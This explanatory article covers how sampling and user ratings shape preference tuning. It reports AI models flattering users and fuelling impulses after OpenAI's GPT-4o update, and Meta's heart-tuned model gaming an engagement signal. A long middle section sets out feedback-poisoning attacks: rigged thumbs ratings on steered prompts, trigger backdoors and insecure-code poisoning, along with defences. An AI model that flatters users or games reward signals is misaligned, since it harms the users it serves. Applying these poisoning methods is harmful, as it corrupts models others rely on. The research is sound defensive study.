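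BlenderBot's logs also show that users who seemed to provoke the bot drew more inappropriate messages from it and rated its messages less often. Xu and colleagues separated out conversations in which more than 5% of messages had triggered a safety filter, a rough sign that the user was provoking the bot. The bot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in these conversations, compared with 0.6% in the others. Users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the bot's messages in these conversations, compared with 2.6% in the others, and they also used the thumbs-down less.

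## Does the sampling distribution change what preference tuning learns?

Confounding and selective rating distort the ratings that reach the log. The sampling distribution can also affect what a model learns from complete and honest ratings, because it determines how often training compares one response with another. It has no effect in one idealised case, where ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, data is unlimited, and every response has some chance of appearing.

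### When sampling makes no difference

Take a single full context with $K$ possible responses. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$, with $P_{ii} = \tfrac12$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of samples that are response $i$. If both members of a pair are independent draws, the pair $(i, j)$ turns up with probability $\mu_i \mu_j$. Write $\theta_i = \beta \log(\pi_i / \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$ for the score that DPO implicitly gives response $i$. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is

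$$-\sum_{i,j} \mu_i \mu_j P_{ij} \log \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

For any one pair, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ equals $P_{ij}$. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the true scores achieve this for every pair. The weights $\mu_i \mu_j$ determine how much an error on each pair adds to the loss, but the true scores produce no errors, so they minimize the loss whatever the weights are. Similarly, if a set of points lies on a straight line, the best-fitting line is the same however one weights the points.

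Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this is the only such case for DPO. If the best policy is the same under every $\mu$, it must be best when nearly all samples are responses $i$ and $j$, and then it has to match $P_{ij}$ exactly. Since this holds for any pair, all the preferences must fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores.

Single ratings need a weaker condition than pairwise comparisons. A model trained with cross-entropy loss to predict hearts or thumbs estimates each response's approval rate separately. If the model is flexible enough, every response appears, and everybody rates, then how often each response is sampled affects only the precision of the estimates.

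### Responses that never appear

If some responses never reach a rater, DPO no longer has a single best policy. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of responses in the data. Scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor and spreading the freed probability over responses outside the data in any way would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

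Suppose tuning on the tablecloth question should give freezing a probability of 46% and ironing 54%, and no rater saw a third answer, scrubbing the cloth with cold water. A policy that gives freezing 23%, ironing 27% and scrubbing 50% has exactly the same DPO loss. The RLHF objective does determine the probability of scrubbing, because its reward term and KL penalty apply to every answer the policy gives, but its reward model has to extrapolate how users would rate an answer they never saw.

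Kim and colleagues also work out what one small training step does. A response's log-ratio changes in proportion to both its share of the data and the difference between its true win rate and the win rate the current policy implies. A response that doesn't appear in the data therefore gets no update.

The calculation treats responses as separate, but a real model produces them all with the same weights. When the team trained on a single pair, the winner became more likely and the loser less likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. However, a response similar in meaning to the winner also became noticeably more likely. How tuning affects the probability of an unseen response therefore depends on how closely it resembles the responses users saw.

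### Limited data

With limited data, the sampling distribution affects how quickly DPO learns, even if Bradley-Terry holds. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, $C$. They describe each response by numerical features. $C$ is the smallest number for which the features of the target policy's responses vary, in every direction, at most $C$ times as much as those of the sampled responses. It is large when the target policy often gives responses that the starting policy rarely gives, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the distance $R$ between the two policies' parameters.

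A developer who collects all comparisons from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, about

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

of them to bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target. A developer who tunes in rounds, and collects each round's comparisons from the latest version, needs about

$$C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon} + \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring constants and smaller factors. The early rounds make the relevant responses more common, so poor coverage no longer multiplies the cost of precision. Each batch still has to be large enough to contain some of the rare responses, roughly $C$ comparisons.

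Kim, Yun and colleagues compared training on a fixed set of responses with training on fresh responses each round. They used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model in place of human raters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, the original model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0%. Three passes over the fixed set raised it to 41.3%, and three rounds with fresh responses raised it to 45.4%. In a separate summarisation test, training on a fixed set stopped helping early and then made the model worse.

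The advantage may depend on how far training has progressed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes an earlier stage, when diverse responses help most, and a later one, when their quality matters more. It uses a score to judge which stage a model has reached.

### When no single score fits

When users' tastes differ, their combined preferences rarely fit one set of scores. How often each response is sampled can then change the ranking DPO learns, even with unlimited data, as in Shirali and colleagues' example.

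IPO, or Identity Preference Optimization, is the easiest method to analyse here because its solution fits on one line. IPO values a response by its chance of beating a random response drawn from $\mu$, which is

$$(P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

Like DPO, it trains on pairs. With $\theta_i$ as before, its loss is

$$\sum_{i,j} \mu_i \mu_j P_{ij}\Big(\theta_i - \theta_j - \tfrac12\Big)^2$$

Every pair occurs in both orders. Adding the terms for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, and using $P_{ji} = 1 - P_{ij}$, gives

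$$\mu_i \mu_j \Big[\big(\theta_i - \theta_j - (P_{ij} - \tfrac12)\big)^2 + \text{constant}\Big]$$

So IPO is a weighted least-squares fit. It tries to make the gap between two scores equal to the margin by which one response's win rate exceeds 50%, and it weights each pair by how often the pair appears. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\theta_i$ is zero:

$$\sum_j \mu_j\big(\theta_i - \theta_j - P_{ij} + \tfrac12\big) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_i = (P\mu)_i + \text{a constant shared by all responses}$$

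Let $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means a weaker pull towards the reference policy. (Chen and colleagues call this quantity $\beta$.) Solving $\theta_i = \beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$ for the policy gives

$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \odot \mathrm{softmax}(\eta P \mu)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the softmax exponentiates each entry and rescales the results to sum to one. When $\mu$ is uniform, $P\mu$ ranks responses by the Borda count. Any other $\mu$ gives a weighted Borda count, in which opponents with higher probability under $\mu$ count for more.

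### Three answers and two winners

Suppose there are three answers to the wax question:

1. Take the cloth to a dry cleaner.
2. Iron it through brown paper.
3. Scrub it with cold water.

The dry cleaner is the best of the three answers for 55% of users and the worst for the other 45%, who don't want to pay, so it beats each of the other two 55% of the time. Ironing beats scrubbing 95% of the time. Bradley-Terry can't fit these numbers, because the dry cleaner's win rate over ironing and ironing's win rate over scrubbing would require the dry cleaner to beat scrubbing about 96% of the time, rather than 55%.

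The table gives IPO's scores under two sampling distributions, and the policy it learns from a uniform reference policy with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Sampling shares | | Dry cleaner | Ironing | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Score | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.333 |
| | Learned probability | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | Score | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.093 |
| | Learned probability | 56.5% | 42.9% | 0.6% |

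With equal shares, ironing wins because it so often faces scrubbing, which it beats easily. When 90% of the samples are ironing, scrubbing hardly appears, and the dry cleaner's narrow lead over ironing decides the matter. The dry cleaner's score minus ironing's is

$$0.05\,(\mu_1 + \mu_2) - 0.40\,\mu_3$$

which is positive whenever $\mu_3$ is below one ninth. The winner thus depends only on how often the least popular answer appears.

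DPO has the same tipping point. At its optimum,

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

for every response $i$. The right-hand side grows with $\theta_i$, so the response with the highest $(P\mu)_i$ also gets the highest DPO score. In the example, DPO's scores imply that the dry cleaner would beat ironing 39% of the time under equal shares and 53% of the time under the skewed shares. The true figure is 55% in both cases.

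Whoever sets $\mu$ can therefore determine which response wins. If training used only one full context and every draw, the logging policy would set $\mu$. But a tuned model generalizes across contexts, and users influence the mixture through their prompts, the extra responses they request and their choice of which responses to rate.

### How far the order can move

Chen and colleagues show that with three or more responses, there are transitive preferences for which some choice of $\mu$ puts the best response in any position from first to second-to-last. Preferences are transitive here if the responses can be ordered so that each one wins at least half of its comparisons with those below it.

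In their construction, the best response narrowly beats every other response, while each of the others almost always beats the responses ranked below it. If nearly all samples are the worst response, the best response beats it only a little more than half the time, while the responses ranked in between nearly always beat it. Those responses therefore all score higher than the best one, which ranks ninth out of ten when there are ten responses. For some other transitive preferences, no sampling distribution that includes every response recovers the whole order.

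If a response beats every other head to head, there is always a sampling distribution $\mu$ under which it ranks first. One such $\mu$ samples that response almost all the time. Its score is then close to one half because it is mostly compared with itself, while the other responses score lower because they usually lose to it. But a developer would need to know the best response in advance, and no fixed $\mu$ works for all preferences.

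The order is safe under every $\mu$ if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$,

$$P_{ik} \ge \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk})$$

Under this condition, if response A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. A higher-ranked response therefore does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and so on any weighted average over opponents. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The wax example doesn't, because the dry cleaner beats scrubbing only 55% of the time, while ironing beats scrubbing 95% of the time. Whenever the condition fails, some sampling distribution reverses the order of at least one pair, because it can put nearly all its weight on the opponent against which the lower-ranked response does better.

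Even when sampling doesn't change the order of the responses, it affects how strongly IPO favours the leading ones. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and −5. If the bad response makes up 90% of the samples, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy makes the best response about 1.3 times as likely as the second-best. If the bad response makes up only 10%, the ratio is about 8, however the rest is split between the other two. Both good responses beat the bad one almost every time, so comparisons with it hardly distinguish between them. Given unlimited data, DPO would learn the same ratio in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the preferences, moving samples towards higher-ranked responses makes the policy learned by IPO more concentrated. Their result for DPO, which covers preferences that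 don't fit Bradley-Terry, is weaker and applies to small changes in sampling.

### When the tuned model produces the next data

A chatbot company usually tunes its model more than once, each time on users' ratings of the latest version, as Cursor does. Chen and colleagues model this loop with two mixing parameters between 0 and 1. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how closely the reference policy follows the latest model, and $\lambda$ is the share of responses that the latest model generates. With $\pi_t$ as the policy in round $t$ and $\pi_0$ as a fixed source of other responses,

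$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha} \odot \exp(\eta P \mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the reference policy never changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is always the previous round's model. At $\lambda = 1$ all the data are on-policy.

**Oscillation.** Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds of users prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Whichever response is most common, another one beats it and gains in the next round. The even split is a fixed point: a policy that starts there stays there. Near this point, with $a$ as the winning margin above one half, each round rotates a small deviation and multiplies its size by

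$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \eta^2 \lambda^2}{3}}$$

If this factor exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from the even split and keeps oscillating. In the example, $a = 1/6$. If $\beta = 0.1$ (so $\eta = 10$), all data is on-policy and the reference policy is fixed, the expression under the root is 0.93, and the deviation slowly shrinks to zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expression is 1.18, and the deviation grows. With $\alpha = 1$, any amount of on-policy data makes the even split unstable.

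DPO is more sensitive. The second term in its version of the formula is 16 times as large, because the log-odds change four times as fast as the win rate near an even split. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only on-policy data, DPO therefore oscillates in this example even if the reference policy never changes.

**Collapse.** With strongly transitive preferences the danger is that one response takes nearly all the probability. Let $g$ be the difference between two responses' scores, $(P\mu)_i - (P\mu)_j$. In each round, the new log-odds between them are $\alpha$ times the old ones, plus $1 - \alpha$ times those of the original reference policy, plus $\eta g$. If $g$ stays constant, the log-odds settle at the reference value plus

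$$\frac{\eta g}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the eventual effect is ten times that of a single round. At $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds grow without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the top response's probability then approaches 1 if each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. Constantly refreshing the reference policy is enough to cause this, even when none of the data come from the latest model.

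Kim, Yun and colleagues make the same objection to refreshing the reference policy. If the true reward is $r$, $k$ rounds of otherwise perfect training produce a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{k r/\beta}$, as if the reward were $k$ times as large. In the two-answer version of the wax question, one round with $\beta = 1$ raised ironing from 30% to 54%. Five rounds would raise it to 98%, although users like it no more than before.

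The team tested this with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and measures each update from the previous policy. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate reached 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracts part of the reward already learned was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small, but they match the prediction.

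Kim, Bai and colleagues instead recommend updating the reference policy along with the data, so that training can reach good responses that the original model rarely gives. REBEL's early gains suggest that this can work for a few rounds, even if repeating it indefinitely would concentrate the policy too much.

**Stability.** Chen and colleagues give a condition under which IPO converges to one policy from any starting point:

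$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \big\rVert_2 < 1$$

The matrix inside the norm contains the margins above and below one half, and the norm measures the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A developer can satisfy the condition by updating less aggressively, keeping the reference policy closer to the original, or mixing in responses from other sources. The condition is cautious because, with a fixed reference policy, it guarantees convergence in the three-group example only for $\eta\lambda$ below about 6.9, while the even split becomes unstable only above 10.4. It guarantees that the policy settles, but the policy may settle on giving one response nearly all the time.

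### Simulations with HelpSteer

To see whether these patterns occur outside hand-picked examples, Chen and colleagues simulated the loop with preferences built from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, which contains 35,331 responses scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with at least four responses and chose four responses per prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied the sigmoid function to the difference in scores to get a preference probability. Because different pairs could use different attributes, the preferences could contain cycles.

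Of the resulting preference matrices, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive. The team ran IPO on each for 3,000 rounds from a uniform policy. On the cyclic matrices, oscillations became stronger on average as $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ increased, though their size varied widely between matrices. On the strongly transitive ones, increasing either parameter drove the policy's entropy towards zero, so one response took nearly all the probability. In one example, the policy settled within the first 30 rounds.

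DPO behaved similarly, but its oscillations depended mainly on $\eta$ and $\lambda$ and hardly at all on $\alpha$. When Chen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ separately on the strongly transitive matrices, a larger share of on-policy data slightly increased the final entropy for both IPO and DPO. This qualifies their claim that more on-policy sampling pushes the policy towards collapse. Aggressive updates and a reference policy that follows the latest model did more to concentrate the policy.

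These calculations use four-by-four matrices and no language model. Choosing the attributes at random also makes inconsistent preferences more likely, so the counts don't measure how often real users' preferences form cycles. The team excluded 2,455 matrices, about a third of the total, that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive. In those matrices the responses have a consistent order, but changing the sampling distribution can reverse part of it.

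## Can one user exploit this deliberately?

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), a simulated attacker used only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to change how a small model ranked true and false answers to questions that contained no steering text. The attack had much less effect on what the model wrote when it answered freely. Developers have seen two safeguards against such attacks. Users can't write a false claim into the training data as the model's answer, because the log holds only responses the model produced, and developers have hoped that other users' honest ratings would outweigh one person's dishonest ones. The paper found a way around the first safeguard and evidence that the second is weaker than it appears.

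### How the attack works

The attacker writes a steered prompt that makes the model give a true answer about half the time and a chosen false answer the other half. They press thumbs-up when the false answer appears and thumbs-down when the true one does. If the company later tunes its model on these ratings, the false answer may become more likely even when someone else sends the neutral prompt.

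Ordinary steering doesn't produce the even split. In the tablecloth example, the user who mentioned her grandmother's iron got the ironing answer nearly every time. Her thumbs-up can hardly raise that answer's probability in that context, because it is already close to one. An attacker who sent the neutral prompt would almost never get the false answer, and so would almost never have a chance to reward it.

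Suppose only two answers are possible and the false one has probability $p$. At the start of KTO training, every rating has the same weight, provided the developer weights the two labels equally. A thumbs-up on the false answer then raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, and a thumbs-down on the true answer raises them in proportion to $p$. The false answer appears with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, so the average push per rated message is proportional to

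$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, but the split needn't be exactly even. A two-to-one split still gives 89% of the maximum, whereas $p = 0.99$ or $0.01$ gives only about 4%. In a workshop poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer to a steered prompt 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. So large commercial models can also be steered into a near-even split, but of these three the team tuned only Zephyr.

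The effect can spread from the steered prompt to the neutral one because the model answers both with the same weights, and the prompts share a subject and often some wording. In the team's more effective variant, the steered prompt also contained the neutral question.

On its own, a record like this looks normal because the company's model produced the response and the rating is a valid click. The answer is also chosen at random, as in a fair experiment, but the only participant is lying about the result. *Leaderboard Hacking* describes a related tactic, in which a voter on a public model ranking asks only the kinds of questions that a favoured model handles well.

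### Results on multiple-choice questions

Hilel and colleagues tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback and stood in for ordinary users' ratings. A script simulated the logs by combining prepared prompts and answers into records and assigning each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by rule.

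The first tests were about two invented animals, Wag and Drizzle. The team gave the tuned model a question and two statements, one from the attacker and one typical of the model's answers before the attack, such as that Wag is a dog-walking app. They then checked which statement the model assigned a higher probability. For comparison, the team ran a version in which the attacker could write the responses directly into the dataset.

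Another set of tests used four false headlines about real subjects, including a sudden fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency rise in interest rates. The team varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary examples and trained 60 models per headline for each combination.

| Test | Hostile examples | Ordinary examples | False answers without attack | False answers with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, attacker writes the responses | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
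| Invented animals, steered prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, steered prompt with the neutral question | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Fake news, less ordinary data | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Fake news, more ordinary data | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but a model with no preference either way would also score about 50%. At 51%, the model may have lost its original preference without acquiring a firm new one. The 65% figure is better evidence that it had learned the false claim. The fake-news test had a weaker starting point, an overall baseline of 34%, which the team attributes to the small model's tendency to make things up.

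None of this showed up on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who relied on such a test before release would have missed it. The model scored 63.2% before tuning and 62.9% after the attack with direct access to the data, and stayed at around 60% in the other experiments.

The team also tried to make the model write insecure code that skips checking a web server's identity. Versions of the study differ tenfold in how many hostile examples the attacker supplied. The latest reports success rates of 53% and 60% with 2,000 training examples, of which 200 (10%) were hostile. An earlier version reports 53% with 5,000 examples, of which 2,000 (40%) were hostile.

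### Free answers and DPO

Real users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When Hilel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animals, the answers mostly stayed the same. One run reached a 16% success rate, but only when half of its 10,000 training examples were hostile. Their poster gives success rates of 11% for invented entities and 8% for fake news, both with large amounts of training data. It also reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in response to open requests.

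In these tests, GPT-4o scored each answer for explicit repetition of the false claim and for subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. Explicit repetition counted for 70% of the total, and an answer counted as poisoned if its combined score reached 0.4. The low rates are therefore not due to a requirement for word-for-word repetition.

The two kinds of test can disagree because the multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of given sentences, while the free-conversation test measures how often the model produces the false one. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a competing true sentence has a probability of one in two thousand. The attack now succeeds on the multiple-choice test, but in free conversation the model would still give the false sentence only once in a thousand answers, because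 many other sentences share the remaining probability. The multiple-choice results therefore show that ratings can change what a model treats as plausible, but not that an attacker can reliably get the claim in front of other users.

When the team replaced KTO with DPO, the effects were much smaller, at 11% and 5%. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they write that the effects persist under both methods and so don't depend on the loss. These figures support the claim that DPO doesn't rule out the attack, but they give little reason to think the two methods are equally vulnerable.

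*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested an attacker who supplied 10% of the DPO training pairs to try to make the model express a negative view of AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. The paper suggests a possible explanation, which is that DPO can widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred response likely.

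However, DPO is not a reliable defence. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked a small model that handles images and text. With 8% of the DPO data poisoned, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80% of the time on one task. On two of the three tasks, the effect was strong by the second pass over the data and stayed strong through the fifth.

### What earlier attackers could control

In most earlier studies of poisoned preference data, the attacker could write or edit the responses. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They had another model write suitable responses and added these to two public datasets, with poisoned pairs making up 1% to 5% of the data. A reward model trained on this data scored the planted responses above the original winners 80% to 95% of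 the time, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same.

The team then sampled 32 answers per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the language model on those answers. After three rounds, the attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Getting the model to mention a target unfavourably was harder, but in 10 of the 12 favourable cases it praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even to irrelevant prompts.

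Those attackers corrupted both the fine-tuning data and the ratings. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples, because a reward model can favour a response only after the language model has produced it. An attacker can get around this limit while collecting ratings by using a prompt that steers the model toward the false answer. But if a company then trained a reward model and sampled fresh answers to neutral prompts, the false answer might again be too rare to reward. Hilel and colleagues tested KTO and DPO, which don't sample fresh answers this way, so their results may overstate the risk to a pipeline like Meta's.

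*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models trained with DPO. The attacker edited the preferred responses in 3% of the data to mention a brand or political topic, and added a short trigger phrase to the matching prompts. When the trigger appeared, mentions rose by an average of less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. Because the effect varied so much between models, Hilel and colleagues' experiments on one model can show that the attack is possible but are weak evidence of how other models would respond.

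Hilel and colleagues' attacker influences both the prompt and the rating, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Some earlier studies considered attackers with less control. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied a dishonest annotator who changed only the rankings. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied attacks through the prompts that users supply.

### Does the number of hostile examples matter more than their share?

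A large volume of honest ratings may not protect a popular chatbot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied two other kinds of training and found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

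Supervised fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of hostile examples, increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and their result may not extend to it. In their setting, clean data almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so they provide little evidence against the behaviour it sets off. An attacker who targets a neutral prompt may face opposition, because other users can ask the same question and reward the true answer. If nobody else asks about the subject, the attacker's position is much closer to the one Souly and colleagues studied.

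Hilel and colleagues' fake-news test is more direct evidence because it varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary examples separately. With 1,000 hostile examples, increasing the ordinary examples from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the hostile share of the data from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%. The hostile share therefore wasn't the main factor over this range, though the extra ordinary data weakened the attack somewhat.

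The ordinary examples were also poorly suited to counteracting the false headlines. They came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr had already been trained on, and the team chose the dataset partly because it should have little effect on the model's behaviour. The examples were also unrelated to the headlines. Honest ratings on the same subjects might have protected the model better than the same number of unrelated ones.

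*PoisonBench* doesn't establish whether the share of poisoned data or the number of hostile examples matters, although its results may seem to favour the share. Fu and colleagues describe a log-linear relationship between that share and the frequency of the planted mention. For Llama-3-8B and the target "Tesla", each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the frequency by about four. But they varied the share within one dataset, so the number of hostile examples rose with it.

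Some theoretical work suggests that a small fixed number may not always be enough. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues analysed how many samples an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), their analysis shows that misleading RLHF by adding examples to a fixed dataset may require many of them.

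In a real product, an attacker's share of the feedback depends on the number of ratings, which may be far smaller than the number of messages. One extra person who rated 200 messages would have supplied half the ratings in the Google logs that Nam and colleagues examined. But 200 examples would be only 0.02% of the million on which Meta trained its heart predictor, and nobody has shown that the feedback attack works at such a low share.

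### Possible defences

Hilel and colleagues did not attack a live product or test any defences, such as filtering, limiting ratings per account, or reweighting records by how likely each response was. They contacted major providers about the vulnerability and acknowledge that undisclosed filters may already block the attack. No one appears to have independently replicated the full attack, from steered prompts to a tuned model's answers.

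Several defences exist for related problems. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or downweights the preference pairs that most influence training. It targets attackers who reverse the labels on existing pairs. An attacker with a steered prompt creates new records instead, and it's unclear whether this defence would detect them. Changing the loss may help a little. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, the average attack success was 23 points under IPO and 30 under DPO.

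Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest getting the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from separate sources, or getting the reward model's data from a trusted source. When they used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned language model's answers, it seldom picked planted answers until those made up the majority. A company could likewise train the reward model on trusted raters' judgments and use customers' messages only as prompts, much as the InstructGPT team did. But it would lose the information that made users' ratings attractive.

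Later training on clean data may also weaken an attack. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, further clean training slowly eroded a backdoor that made the model switch languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied false claims planted in public comments, another route open to ordinary people. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. But preference tuning happens later than pretraining, so less training may follow it, and a persistent attacker can add new ratings to each batch.

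Some training methods don't use users' ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that poisoned preferences can't affect GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, when an automatic rule checks the answers, because no outside preference labels are used. Automatic checking suits tasks such as arithmetic, but it is much less useful for tone or helpfulness, which a program can't easily check and which are among the main reasons to collect users' ratings.

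## What has happened when models were trained on their users' signals?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described unwanted behaviour that emerged, without any attacker, when they trained models on their users' reactions. Users' influence on sampling may have caused it, because training applied ratings given in some contexts to others where they were misleading. Or the ratings may have been a poor measure of quality, whoever wrote the prompts. None of the companies reports an experiment that cleanly separates these explanations, but their A/B tests help. These tests randomly assign users to an old or a new model, so both models get similar people with similar requests. If users favour the new model and it turns out to be worse, the problem is mainly what the company measured.

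### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how training used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

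A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, and reinforcement learning will make it more common.

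OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not compare models trained with and without each change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, but the ratings can't explain everything. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company normally uses thumbs ratings to shape its models. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, also describes a run of puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received that March, a month before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

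The best evidence about what went wrong is the A/B test, in which the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

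Random assignment gave both models similar users, so differences in who asked what can't explain the favourable result. Users approved of answers that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them. OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Users' influence on the context may have worsened sycophancy. OpenAI saw some cases in which stored memory increased it, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

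### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows more clearly how users' influence on sampling can mislead a reward model. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

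The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. They differed only in the weight given to the heart-prediction score. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
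| Heart rate relative to the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score relative to the first version | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

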